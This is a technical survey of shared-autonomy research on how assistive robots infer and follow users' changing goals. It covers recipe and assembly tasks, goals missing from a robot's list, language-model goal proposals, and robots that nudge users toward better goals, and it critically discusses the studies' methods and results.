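Suppose a cook fetches tomatoes and lettuce for a salad, then decides to make stew instead and boils water. No recipe includes all three steps, so an assistant that counts every action can't match them to a goal. An assistant that counts only the latest action can narrow the goal to pasta or stew, but it may fetch tomatoes that are already on the counter. It works best to count fetching the tomatoes as progress on the new dish and ignore fetching the lettuce.

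Geib and Goldman (2003), in *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment*, called recognising that someone has given up a plan an open problem and offered a formal solution based on revising a probabilistic model. Once a robot recognises this, it must still decide what to keep from the abandoned plan.

### Several versions of the past

Ghose and colleagues designed a method for this, in which a person and a robot take turns to perform steps such as fetching an ingredient or turning on the stove. It has five parts:

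1. The robot has a bank of action sequences for each goal. Most recipes allow many orders, so the bank holds many sequences per recipe, though not all of them.
2. It tracks up to three subsets of the person's past actions. Each subset is a guess about which actions still matter, and every new action joins all of them.
3. After each action, it checks whether any subset fits a goal, meaning that a stored sequence for that goal contains all the subset's actions. Their order does not matter. If no subset fits any goal, the robot declares a goal change.
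4. It then builds new subsets from the past actions and the latest one, discarding the least general actions first. An action is general if it occurs in many of the stored sequences.
5. It looks a few turns ahead from each subset and picks a step that is useful now and will make the person's next steps more revealing.

The third part resembles Fern and Tadepalli's consistent goal set, except that an empty set now triggers a fresh look at the past.

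In the example, the set {tomatoes, lettuce, water} fits no recipe, so the robot concludes that the goal has changed. It removes lettuce first because lettuce occurs in one recipe and tomatoes occur in three. The remaining set, {tomatoes, water}, fits both pasta and stew. Ranking actions this way greatly reduces the search. Fourteen actions have 16,384 possible subsets, but the robot stops as soon as it finds three that fit a goal.

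To look ahead, the robot counts how many of the still plausible recipes each step would help, and it prefers the steps with the highest count. Suppose the cook has fetched only tomatoes. Oil and boiling water each help two recipes, while lettuce, pasta and carrots each help one, so the robot brings the oil and boils the water first. Whichever of the remaining three ingredients the cook fetches next then identifies the recipe. Ghose and colleagues call steps that identify the recipe differentiating actions.

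Unlike the repeated probing that Javdani and colleagues avoided, this burdens the user little, because the robot learns more by taking the steps that are most likely to help anyway. The count includes only the robot's turns. If it also included the person's turns, the robot would favour futures in which the person takes the common steps, which reveal the least.

The search covers five likely actions per turn to a depth of three, and each decision takes the robot two to five seconds. That delay is acceptable between steps of a recipe but far too slow for joystick control.

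### From a smoothie to a parfait

Ghose and colleagues tried the method on a physical robot, with one of the researchers as the only participant. The participant set out to make a berry smoothie. Once the berries had been fetched and the blender was on, the robot brought yogurt and a glass. The participant then put the yogurt in the glass instead of the blender, because they now wanted a fruit parfait.

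A running blender and yogurt in a glass do not belong to the same recipe, so the robot quickly detected the change. The berries, yogurt and glass were still useful for the parfait, and the robot went on to fetch oatmeal and add fruit. In a second run with the same first steps and moment of change, the robot used Jain and Argall's recursive filter. It identified the smoothie correctly but had trouble recognising the parfait until the last step.

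This demonstration included only one switch, made by someone who knew how the system worked. At each robot step, the researchers checked whether the right recipe was among the top three predictions, which is more lenient than requiring it to come first. The person also said each action aloud so that the robot could match it to a step in its bank. A camera could identify the actions instead, but the researchers did not test the method with someone who stays silent, such as the mason on the noisy building site.

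### Changes the rule misses

The robot cannot declare a goal change while any of its subsets still fits a goal. This is often harmless. If the cook has only fetched tomatoes when they switch from salad to stew, the robot has nothing to correct, because the tomatoes fit the stew too.

It does harm when the mixture of old and new actions fits a third goal. Suppose the cook fetches tomatoes and oil for a salad, then boils water for a stew. Pasta is now the only recipe that contains all three steps, so the robot detects no change in goal and may fetch pasta, which the cook never wanted. It discovers the mistake only when the cook fetches carrots. The doorman in the earlier example could become certain of the wrong object in the same way, but here the robot can recover.

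The rule may also be slower to catch a second goal change. After the first change, the robot tracks several shortened versions of the action history, and all of them must fail before it declares another change. Shorter versions are less likely to fail because they contain fewer actions that can conflict with the next step.

Mistakes cause the opposite error. Suppose a cook making a salad has tomatoes and lettuce and picks up carrots by accident. No goal fits all three ingredients, so the robot concludes that the goal has changed. It always keeps the latest action, so it discards the lettuce, keeps the carrots and infers that the cook wants a stew. If the cook next fetches oil, again no goal fits, and the robot can drop the carrots and return to the salad. The robot's help is misdirected for one turn. A user model that allowed for mistakes would have weighed the carrots against the lettuce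 instead of treating a single impossible combination as proof of a new goal.

### What 870 simulated changes show

The main test used 30 recipes for pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothies and parfaits. Simulated cooks started one recipe and finished another, which gives 30 × 29 = 870 pairs. Ghose and colleagues ran each pair three times, with one goal change per run. An average run took 28.7 steps, shared between cook and robot. Some cooks never made mistakes, others had a 10% chance of making one at each step, and a third group kept the same recipe throughout. The error-prone cooks took about 14 actions each, so they made roughly 1.4 mistakes per run, compared with one real goal change.

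One of the three baselines was the recursive filter, adapted to recipe steps. The other two choose actions that reveal the goal but assume it stays the same, and they served mainly to show how much is lost by ignoring goal changes.

When cooks changed recipes, the new method found the new recipe sooner, stopped making wrong guesses earlier and needed fewer extra steps to finish the meal than all three baselines, whether or not the cooks made mistakes. When the recipe stayed fixed, the new method and the recursive filter both made their last wrong guess around the midpoint of the run, earlier than the other two baselines.

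The time of the robot's last wrong guess is a more reliable measure of recognition than the time of its first correct guess. An early correct guess may be luck, as Ghose and colleagues acknowledge. A robot guessing at random among 30 recipes would have a 38% chance of picking the right one at least once in 14 attempts.

Unlike the recursive filter, the new method selects past actions, plans ahead to reveal the goal, and estimates goal probabilities with a classifier trained on 300,000 sample sequences. The comparison tests all three differences together, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from deciding which actions still count. Ghose and colleagues attribute the filter's weakness to its short memory, but the length of that memory depends on Δ, and they do not give the value they used. The cook's rate of about one goal change per 14 actions would suggest a Δ near 0.07.

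The choice of recipe pairs also limited how much old actions could help. Every second recipe was equally common after every first one, so a cook's actions before the switch were almost no help in predicting what they would want afterwards. The robot could use those actions only to work out which steps were already done. The actions that helped it identify the new recipe came after the switch but before the robot noticed it. A person at home is probably more likely to turn a smoothie into a parfait than into a stew, because the berries are already out. Keeping relevant past actions should therefore help more at home than it did in this test.

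The simulated cooks also followed the recipes in the robot's bank and, like the players in Fern and colleagues' cooking game, never improvised. No action could be repeated, which suits a recipe better than a workshop, where people often have to redo a step.

### When only the subtask changes

Many tasks have one overall goal and several subtasks that people do in whatever order they like. The overall goal stays the same, but a robot helping with the current subtask faces much the same inference problem as when a person changes goals.

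Game researchers worked on this early. In *CAPIR*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2011) built a computer-controlled dog that helps a human player catch three ghosts in a maze. Only the human can shoot, and the ghosts run away, so the dog has to cut off their escape. The researchers wanted to relax Fern and Tadepalli's assumption that the user has one goal per episode. In their model, the player has a 20% chance of switching to another ghost at each turn, so the average pursuit lasts five turns. The dog tracks the player's target with a filter like Jain and Argall's and chooses its actions by hindsight optimisation.

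Treating each ghost as a separate MDP also reduces the computation. In a maze with 100 squares, a player, a dog and three ghosts can be arranged in 10 billion ways. With only one ghost there are a million, so the three MDPs have three million in total. But the dog then cannot plan to herd two ghosts together.

Twenty graduate students played five levels twice, once with the program controlling the dog and once with an expert from the research team, without knowing which was which. On the first three levels, more than half of the ratings placed the program equal to or above the expert. On the fifth level, pairs with the program took only 4.3% longer on average. The program did worse on the fourth level because one route could lead to any of the three ghosts. It started by treating all three as equally likely and needed several turns to identify the target, which the human expert recognized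 sooner. Nguyen and colleagues did not report separately how the program performed when players changed ghosts, so the study is stronger evidence for the whole system than for its 20% switching rule.

The dog could not plan to reduce its own uncertainty. POMCoP, a 2012 planner for game sidekicks, added this ability. In its test game, two cops must corner a robber in a building with one-way doors. A sidekick that guesses the wrong robber and steps through a door may have to take a long detour. It can instead wait a turn to see which way the human goes, or use a turn to ask. POMCoP compares these options by what the sidekick would know after each one.

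Some recent systems allow the person to change subtasks only after finishing one. In Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025), *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference*, the assistant updates its belief with a fixed-goal rule until the person finishes a subtask. It then discards that belief and simulates which unfinished subtask the person would go to next, mixing in some random choice. This handles the "next subtask" event from the earlier table well, since finishing one subtask is a good reason to expect another. But a person who switches partway through a subtask is as hard to follow as in any fixed-goal model. The two approaches are easy to combine by using a small Δ while a subtask is under way and making a new prediction when it ends.

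### Beliefs on two levels

In a workshop, the robot may also need to know how the person wants to work with it. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025) studies the assembly of four pairs of tight-fitting wire connectors. The person aligns each pair by hand, in any order, and the robot presses it together. If a connector fails to close, the person takes hold of the robot and guides it to the right spot.

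The robot tracks the person's goals on two levels, arranged as a tree. The lower level is where the person's hand is heading, which can be one of the four connectors, the area with the loose parts, or the robot's gripper. The upper level is the kind of interaction the person wants. Reaching for the gripper belongs under "cooperation", and the other five destinations belong under "coexistence", in which the robot works on its own and keeps out of the way.

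The tracker passes evidence up the tree and then probabilities back down thirty times a second. Suppose the probability of coexistence is 90%. Given coexistence, connector 3 has a probability of 80% and the four other destinations have 5% each. The next hand movement has a relative likelihood of 1 for connector 3, 2 for each of the other four, and 6 for the gripper.

- *Up:* The likelihood of coexistence is the weighted average of its five destinations, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. For cooperation it is 6, because the gripper is its only destination.
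- *Upper level:* Bayes' rule lowers coexistence from 90% to 64% and raises cooperation from 10% to 36%.
- *Down:* Within coexistence, connector 3 now has 67%. Multiplied by 64%, this gives it an overall probability of 43%, down from 72%.

This example leaves out the prediction step, without which a plain list of six destinations would give the same answers. The tree matters in that step because it allows different chances of change on each level. Huang and colleagues set the probability of keeping the same goal to 0.99 per update on both levels. A hand on its way to connector 3 therefore has a 1% chance per update of switching to cooperation, but about a 0.25% chance of switching to any one of the other four destinations. A plain list with the same probability of keeping the goal would give each alternative 0.2%.

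People are probably not this ready to grab the robot. In an earlier version, *Hierarchical Intention Tracking for Robust Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Assembly Tasks* (2022), Huang, Mun and colleagues expected upper-level intentions to change less often and therefore to need a higher staying probability. The 2025 settings do not use a higher value for the upper level.

A staying probability of 0.99 at 30 updates a second also implies that a goal lasts 3.3 seconds on average and that 45% of goals end within two seconds. The system ignores these short goals because it registers work on a connector only after the belief in that connector has stayed above 80% for at least two seconds. This two-second minimum, rather than the staying probability, keeps a hand passing over a connector from triggering the robot. The system treats the work as finished when the belief falls below 25%.

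Once the system has registered a connector, the connector joins a queue, and the robot presses the queued connectors in order. The person's next move does not remove it from the queue. The system's belief about the current goal can therefore shift to connector 2 as the hand moves there, while connector 1 stays in the queue. The earlier action still affects what the robot does, but it doesn't count as evidence of the current goal. The 2022 version also kept some probability on finished connectors, since the person might have to align one again if the robot's attempt failed.

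### Checking whether the person wants help

When the robot's belief that the person wants to cooperate exceeds 90% for half a second, the robot stops avoiding the person's hand and moves towards it. This is risky if the hand is only passing the gripper on its way elsewhere. The 2025 system therefore switches to a second tree with the same destinations and uses its upper level to check whether the person does want to cooperate. If the hand heads for another destination for more than a second, with a belief above 80%, the robot withdraws and resumes its own work.

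Ten people tested four systems, with six trials on each. Huang and colleagues excluded four trials in which participants departed from the procedure.

| System | Completion time | Energy spent guiding the robot | Failed connectors per trial | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot presses on its own, no guidance | 103 s | None | 1.84 | 2.4 |
| Person guides every step by hand | 64 s | 31.8 J | 0 | 3.0 |
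| First tree only | 171 s | 13.4 J | 0 | 3.4 |
| Both trees | 167 s | 8.9 J | 0 | 3.9 |

Tracking saved people most of the physical work and avoided failed connectors, but it was by far the slowest method, partly because the robot moved at 30% of its normal speed for safety. Repairs also took time, and the fully autonomous robot was faster partly because it left failures unrepaired.

The second tree's benefit should be clearest in trials where the robot wrongly inferred that the person wanted to cooperate. In those trials, people used 9.3 J and took 178 seconds with both trees, compared with 20.5 J and 202 seconds with the first tree alone. Taken at face value, the reported standard errors are too large for either difference to be convincing. The questionnaires give firmer support. Participants rated how well the robot understood the way they wanted to interact at 4.7 out of 5 with both trees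 and 3.7 with one, and they also reported significantly less physical fatigue with both.

Some of these false alarms began with a real change of mind. In one trial, a participant thought a connector had failed and reached for the robot, which started to approach. The participant then saw that the connector was fine and drew back, and the robot returned to its place. Nobody abandoned the assembly itself, so people only switched between connectors or ways of working. The robot's movements towards participants may also have made them feel less safe. They rated the safety of the system with both trees at 3.7, compared with 4.3 when they guided every step themselves. The difference was not statistically significant, but one participant said they felt safer with manual guidance because the robot never moved on its own.

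## When the new goal is not on the robot's list

Most methods described so far assume the user's new goal is already on the robot's list. But someone who loses interest in the left cup may want a bowl that the designers never listed, or one that somebody put on the table a minute ago.

### How a belief settles on the wrong goal

Suppose the robot's list of goals contains only two cups, and the user wants a bowl straight ahead. The right cup is 20 cm to the right of the hand. The left cup is 20 cm to the left and 5 cm further forward. The user pushes forward 1 cm at a time, and the robot compares how much closer the hand has come to each cup, with β = 1.

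| Forward pushes | Distance to the left cup | Distance to the right cup | Belief in the left cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.6 cm | 20.0 cm | 50% |
| 5 | 20.0 cm | 20.6 cm | 77% |
| 10 | 20.6 cm | 22.4 cm | 91% |
| 20 | 25.0 cm | 28.3 cm | 98% |

After ten pushes, the hand is no closer to the left cup than at the start. After twenty, it is further away, yet the robot is almost certain that the user wants the left cup. The probabilities of the two cups must add up to 100%, so they reflect only how the cups compare with each other. The left cup fits the pushes badly, but it gets a high probability because the right cup fits them slightly worse.

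This is an instance of a general result. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states that when the truth is missing from a finite list, belief in the closest listed option tends to 100% as independent observations accumulate. The closest option is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, even if that divergence is large. Joystick pushes are not fully independent, but the table shows the same tendency.

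A goal-transition model doesn't solve the problem, because it can only move probability to other goals on the list. With Δ = 0.05, the robot's belief in the left cup is still 80% after ten pushes. Under Jain and Argall's blending rule, the robot would then have 35% of the control and use it to pull towards the wrong cup.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) measured how often a person reached their goal in a simulated grid where blocks trapped them and an assistant could move the blocks. The assistant had a list of two possible goals. When the person's goal was on the list, they always reached it. When it was missing, they succeeded in 92% of trials if they started in a corner and 55% if they started in the centre. In the failures, the assistant put a block on the true goal, and the person then waited next to it, giving no further evidence of where they wanted to go.

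Extending the list to include every square did not help, as the success rate from the centre was only 50%. Du and colleagues' own assistant tries to increase the number of different situations the person can bring about, without inferring a goal. It succeeded in every trial, but from the centre people needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the assistant had a short, correct list.

Real users have also struggled with a robot whose list of goals was incomplete. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) asked 18 people to grasp an object behind and between two others. One of the assistants had only the two front objects on its list. It switched back and forth between them while the user tried to steer past, and people did worse than when they controlled the robot directly, without help. They rated their frustration at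 5.3 out of 7 with this assistant, compared with 1.6 for direct control, and nobody preferred it.

The assistant based 70% of each object's score on how near it was, and the path to the true target passed right by the wrong objects. Normalisation did not cause the problem, because the scores did not have to add up to 100%.

### Testing whether any known goal fits

The robot can also judge separately how well each goal fits the user's actions, and help only if at least one fits well. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues developed this idea for robots that learn what people want from demonstrations and corrections (*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, 2020). Zurek, Bobu and colleagues applied it to joystick assistance in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, with a method they call Confidence-Aware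 Shared Autonomy (CASA).

CASA estimates the rationality parameter β for each goal instead of fixing it at 1. If the user would have to be very irrational to want a goal, the goal probably isn't theirs. The estimate is

β̂(g) = t · k / (2 · [λ + detour(g)])

Here t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of dimensions in the user's action, and λ is a constant that keeps the estimate finite. The detour is the cost of the path so far, plus the minimum cost of reaching g from the current state, minus the minimum cost of reaching g from the start. The robot's share of control is 1 − 1/β̂, where β̂ is the estimate for the most likely goal, or zero if β̂ is below 1.

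With k = 2, λ = 1 and distance in centimetres as the cost, ten pushes in the bowl example give these results:

| What the user does | Detour for the left cup | β̂ | Robot's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads straight for the left cup | 0 cm | 10 | 90% |
| Heads for the left cup, but two pushes go the opposite way | 4 cm | 2 | 50% |
| Heads for the left cup, but five pushes go the opposite way | 10 cm | 0.91 | 0% |
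| Heads for the unlisted bowl | 10 cm | 0.91 | 0% |

The robot does not help the user on the way to the bowl, although the ordinary belief in the left cup would be 91%. The last two rows also show a weakness that Zurek and colleagues acknowledge. A very unsteady user with a known goal can look like someone with a new one, and so lose help when they most need it.

The robot can also make the opposite mistake. If the bowl stood directly behind the left cup, every push would fit the cup until the hand had passed it. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot can mistake a missing goal for slight noise in this way, especially if its list is rich enough to explain almost any single input.

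When β̂ is below a set threshold for every goal, CASA treats the user's goal as missing from the list and requests demonstrations. It then infers a cost function that would explain the demonstrations and adds that function to the list. Because goals are cost functions, the robot can learn a skill such as pouring as well as a new location.

Eleven people tested CASA by steering a simulated arm with a keyboard. For comparison, they also steered without help and with policy blending, where the robot helps more as the hand approaches the predicted goal.

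- *Known goal:* CASA did about as well as policy blending, and both took less effort than steering alone.
- *Unknown goal or skill, before learning:* CASA led to smaller errors and less effort than policy blending, and performed about as well as no help. In the pouring task, policy blending took some users to the wrong place and kept them from pouring.
- *After five demonstrations of each:* CASA reduced effort in both tasks compared with no help. Accuracy improved for pouring but not for the simpler task of reaching a new location.

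Users gave every method poor ratings on the unknown tasks until CASA had learned them. Giving back control prevents harm, but people don't experience it as help. Five demonstrations may also be a lot to ask of someone who finds the arm hard to steer. *SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) avoids a separate teaching phase by having the robot learn from everyday use, such as repeatedly opening the same fridge. The robot returns control when the current movement does not resemble anything it has seen.

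CASA is less suited to a change between two known goals, because it measures the detour over the whole path since the start. In the original example, with a cup 20 cm to each side, the robot has a 90% share after ten pushes to the left. Suppose the user then turns to the right cup. If only their pushes moved the hand, the robot would keep some share for the left cup until the ninth push to the right. It would start to help with the right cup at the twelfth, and its share would be only 48% when the hand arrived. In between, neither cup fits well, so the robot might ask for demonstrations of a goal it already knows. Measuring the detour over only the last few seconds would shorten the delay. The study did not test this case, since participants saw a reference path before each task and followed it.

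### Reading the goals from a camera

If the missing goal is an object in plain view, the robot may be able to find it with a camera. Belsare and colleagues' system, VOSA, makes its list of goals using a depth camera on the robot's wrist. It removes the table and background from the image, counts the objects with a standard detector, and groups the remaining points into that many clusters. The centre of each cluster is a possible goal. The detector can mistake a cup for a vase without affecting the list, as long as it counts the objects correctly.

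In the task with the hidden target, VOSA was faster and took less effort than the assistant with the incomplete list. Most users preferred VOSA, though 38% preferred to steer unaided. In another task, a second person kept putting drinks on the table while the user shelved them. VOSA needed no list of where the drinks were, but it did not significantly outperform an assistant that knew their original positions.

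VOSA uses its camera to find objects to grasp, but not to work out what the user could do with them. The researchers gave it the places where objects could go, and it would not represent "pour the milk" as a goal. VOSA also stops updating its list of goals when the camera is too close to the scene for reliable depth readings, so if a user changes their mind late in a reach, it has to work from an older list.

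The more recent system in *GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) lists regions that the gripper could grasp. In recordings of one operator, the list contained the right target in all 20 steps, and the system took 3.7 seconds on average to make a confident prediction. But building the list took almost five seconds, and the system then kept it fixed until the next trigger, so the list would not include an object that arrived in the meantime.

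### Goals proposed by a language model

In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues let the robot's list of goals change throughout the task. They describe shared autonomy as a particle filter, which represents a belief as a limited set of weighted guesses, called particles, and keeps replacing them. Each particle is a possible goal, such as "open the oven".

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) used a similar method to model how people guess the word someone is spelling with lettered blocks. The model proposes words based on what the person has stacked so far, then discards those that would make the person's actions irrational. It was about as accurate as exact inference over hundreds of words, using a fraction of the computation.

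The robot's version has four steps:

1. *Propose.* A language model receives a description of the scene and a history of completed and rejected goals. Parallel calls each suggest a goal, and the system groups suggestions that mean the same thing.
2. *Stop.* The system processes suggestions until its estimated coverage, 1 − (goals suggested only once) / (all suggestions), reaches 95%. It drops the goals suggested only once and weights the others by how often they came up.
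3. *Reweight.* For each goal, the system compares the user's joystick input with the movement the robot would make to help. The weight is multiplied by exp(β · [s + 1]), where s is the cosine of the angle between the two. The weights are then normalised, with a cap of 95%.
4. *Help.* If the highest weight exceeds 80%, the robot receives 10% of the control. If the input points more than 90 degrees away from the movements for all goals, the user steers alone.

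Suppose there are twenty suggestions: nine for opening the oven, six for picking up the sponge, four for picking up the plate and one for throwing the mustard. The first three goals cover exactly 95% of the suggestions, so the mustard drops out and the other goals start at 47%, 32% and 21%. This keeps the list short but removes unusual goals, and a user who changes their mind may want one of those.

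Once the right goal is on the list, a low starting weight matters little. If the bowl starts at 5% and the cups share the rest, five forward pushes raise its weight above 80% with β = 1. If the robot is wrong, its 10% share of control does little harm. When the user pushes right and the robot pulls left equally hard, the hand still moves right at 80% of its normal speed.

The last test in step 4 cannot detect a missing goal when three listed goals are spread evenly around the hand on a flat table, because every push is then within 60 degrees of one of them. CASA would eventually detect that the path as a whole fits none of them. Fu, Xu and colleagues instead rely on the language model to propose the missing goal in time.

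The robot must also know how to help with a newly proposed goal. The language model writes a short program for each new goal and later revises it using recordings of how the user completed the task. If a goal has no program yet, the system assumes a straight path to the object when it interprets the user's input.

Even when a robot knows the user's goal, its help can make things worse if it is bad at the task. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* compared several ways of sharing control in a study with twelve people. Participants succeeded in 83% of trials when they steered alone, but in only 44% when the robot's share of control depended on its confidence about their goal. Success rose to 92% when the share also depended on an estimate of the robot's ability. To make this estimate, the robot's control model generates four possible movements, and the robot's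 share falls if they differ widely or are jerky. If the robot is 90% confident about the goal but only 20% confident in its own ability, its share of control is 25% instead of 92%, provided that user and robot agree on the direction. A similar check would suit newly proposed goals, since the robot has had little practice with them.

### Committing to one guess, or making none

Fu, Xu and colleagues compared their system with direct joystick control and two other recent systems, CASPER and SAPS. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) also uses a vision-language model to list possible tasks, but its robot commits to a single one. The robot offers help aloud only if several parallel calls to the model identify the same goal. If the user accepts by pressing a key, the robot carries out the whole step alone.

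In the original study, thirteen people used CASPER on a mobile robot for tasks such as fetching a jar of pasta and pouring it into a container of their choice. They succeeded in 88.9% of trials, compared with 76.4% under direct control and 45.0% with a recursive Bayesian method that used the distance to each object. The Bayesian method could choose a sweetener box as the place to pour the pasta because the gripper was moving towards it, whereas CASPER chose the pan.

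Requiring agreement between calls reduced false predictions. But some users found CASPER slow, and some said that when it failed at a task it had inferred correctly, it left the robot in a position that was harder to control. CASPER, like other systems that ask for approval, is also awkward for someone who changes goals after accepting.

SAPS has no list that could omit a goal. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, blend the joystick with a pretrained vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They tried three blending rules with a real arm:

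| Who controls the arm while the user steers | Success |
|---|---|
| User alone | 77.4% |
| Share depends on how well user and robot agree | 67.2% |
| Half each | 64.3% |

Direct control succeeded in 34.5% of trials and the model alone in 8.3%. With all three rules, the model takes over completely when the user lets go of the joystick. A user who switches to the right cup can steer there, but if they pause without changing the instruction, the model returns to the task it was given.

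### The 12-person comparison

Twelve people from a university campus used all four methods to move objects, open things and do other household tasks at a table. For two scenes, the researchers gave SAPS ten extra demonstrations per task and gave CASPER and the particle filter a shared library of suitable skills. They prepared none of the systems for the third scene. Users also told SAPS their goal aloud, so it had information that the particle filter lacked.

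In the prepared scenes, the particle filter succeeded more often and took less total time than SAPS and CASPER. CASPER lost time because users had to override its wrong guesses. It had strong results in its original study, but the later study used a different robot, different tasks and a different language model, so the two results do not show that one-guess systems are always worse.

Success and total time were similar with the particle filter and with direct control, but users spent less time steering with the particle filter. That may be enough to explain why eleven of the twelve users preferred the particle filter.

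In the unprepared scene, users had to steer through the whole task on the first attempt. By the third attempt, all of them finished within the 90-second limit, compared with about 67% for SAPS. Some of this improvement may have come from the users' own practice, because they repeated the scene only with the particle filter.

In this study, goals changed mostly because people finished one subtask and started the next. The researchers did not separately test what happens when someone abandons a goal halfway, which is probably harder for the language model. An open oven is a visible clue that food may go in next, but little in the scene changes when a user stops reaching for one cup and decides on another.

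## When the robot's help changes the user's goal

Users may change goals for their own reasons, such as finding that a cup is empty, but the robot's help can also cause the change. If the robot pulls the user's hand towards the right-hand cup, a user who wanted the left-hand one may settle for the right-hand one. The chance of a goal change then depends on what the robot does, and a robot that models this effect can plan to change the user's goal.

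### A user who may follow the robot

Shared autonomy usually assumes that users are right about their goals. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, drop this assumption. A user may choose a grasp that will slip or stack a heavy item on a fragile one, while the robot has information about a better option. Their robot estimates two hidden quantities together: the user's current goal and the user's adaptability α, which is the chance per step that the user adopts the goal the robot seems to be pursuing. (Earlier sections used α for the robot's share of control. Here it always means adaptability.)

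The goal-transition model then depends on the robot's movements:

P(user switches from g to g′) = α · P(user thinks the robot is heading for g′)

The model assumes that people judge the robot by its last few movements. In the experiment, it uses only the last one. Suppose α is 0.5 and the hand is in front of both cups. If the robot makes a movement that fits only the right cup, a user who wants the left cup has a 50% chance of switching. If it moves straight ahead, which fits both cups equally well, the chance is 25%.

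The robot receives 11 points for reaching the better goal and 10 for the other. It loses 0.32 points for each step in which the user sees it heading for a goal they don't want, or less if its direction is ambiguous. The joystick does not move the arm directly in this model, so without this penalty the robot would always go to the better goal and ignore the user.

These numbers determine how long the robot insists. A user with adaptability α takes 1/α steps on average to switch, so insisting loses 0.32/α points and gains 1. If we ignore the discount on later rewards and assume the goals are far away, insisting is worthwhile when α is above 0.32. If the better goal were worth 5 points more, insisting would be worthwhile for any α above 0.064. The robot's choice therefore depends as much on the designer's scores as on the user's adaptability.

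### An unstable grasp, with two kinds of user

Nikolaidis and colleagues motivate their model with an unstable grasp but do the calculation for a choice between two bottles. The same calculation applies to grasps. Suppose a user steers towards the neck of a bottle, where the grip will slip, and the robot has found a stable grasp lower down. The robot gives equal probability to five values of α (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and moves unmistakably towards the stable grasp. As before, three in four of the user's pushes go towards what they want.

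| Pushes so far | User keeps pushing towards the neck: average α | Chance they still want the neck | User pushes towards the stable grasp: average α | Chance they now want the stable grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 75% | 0.63 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.26 | 79% | 0.69 | 93% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 85% | 0.71 | 98% |

With the first user, the average falls below 0.32 after two pushes. A robot that treated this average as the true value would then give way and help with a grasp it predicts will fail. With the second user, it would continue to the stable grasp.

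But a stubborn user does not always get their way. Three steps of disagreement lose 0.96 points, slightly less than the 1 point at stake, so a robot within three steps of the better goal does best to finish the movement, even if the user will never agree. In simulations by Nikolaidis and colleagues, some users with an α of zero steered forward at first, and by the time the robot had inferred that they were stubborn, it was so close to the better goal that it continued.

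The model also makes the robot quick to conclude that it has persuaded someone. Suppose the robot is 97% sure that the user wants the left cup, pulls right, and then sees one push to the right. A filter with a Δ of 0.05 would raise the probability of the right cup to 20%, while the model with an α of 0.5 raises it to 76%. The larger increase is correct for users who do follow the robot, but it also makes the robot likely to mistake an accidental push in its direction for agreement.

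### Fifty-one people and two bottles

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the model with 51 people, who used a joystick and a robot arm to clear two bottles off a table. Each participant said which bottle the arm should take first, and the researchers then made the other one the better goal. Each person did the task three times with one of three robots. The first always went to the better bottle, the second followed the user's preference, and the third used the adaptability model.

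With the third robot, 12 of 16 participants steered to the other bottle at least once, and 9 did so in the final trial. Only one of those who switched gave a reason unrelated to the robot. With the robot that followed preferences, 2 of 17 participants switched. The difference is good evidence that the third robot caused most of the switches among its users.

Participants rated their trust in the third robot at 3.94 out of 5, significantly higher than trust in the robot that ignored them. The rating was not significantly lower than for the robot that followed preferences, but with groups this small, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers told users of the two responsive robots that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They do not mention giving this warning to the group whose robot ignored them, so the warning may explain part of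 the gap in trust.

The third robot scored significantly higher than the one that followed preferences, but the score only counted how often the arm took the bottle that the participant had not chosen. Neither bottle was better, so the study shows that people will follow a robot but provides little evidence about whether they benefit. Participants were also only choosing which bottle to clear first, and someone who wants a particular drink may resist the robot for longer. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports the same pattern in three settings, including carrying objects together and passing each other in a corridor-like space. Mutual adaptation improved performance, and users trusted the robot about as much as one that simply adapted to them.

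### When only the inputs change

Users may also change how they steer while keeping the same goal. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) had 24 people play a computer game where they popped moving bubbles with a fast, hard-to-control ball. Each person played with three levels of help and described their strategy after each round. The table shows how many players mentioned each approach.

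| Approach | User has full control | User and assistant have half each | Assistant moves the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific tactic, such as moving along diagonals | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Aiming at clusters of bubbles | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Going along with the robot | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Random inputs | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The recorded key presses also differed significantly between all three levels. With half the control, many players aimed roughly at a group of bubbles and left the fine steering to the assistant. A filter that compares each push with the direct route to each bubble could misinterpret this rough aiming. In the last column, key presses had no effect except to indicate to the assistant which bubble the player wanted. The assistant depended most on informative inputs at this level, but ten players described pressing keys more or less at random.

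In a second study, 30 passers-by used a robot arm to pick up one of two cups of sweets. The assistance pulled the arm towards three points in space, none of them at a cup. When participants had half the control, they still succeeded in 35% of their first four trials. The 16 who had done worst then received 80% of the control and a slower arm, and succeeded in 95% of trials. Some participants moved the joystick at first just to see how the arm would respond. Others found positions where the arm stayed fairly still and started to lower it from there.

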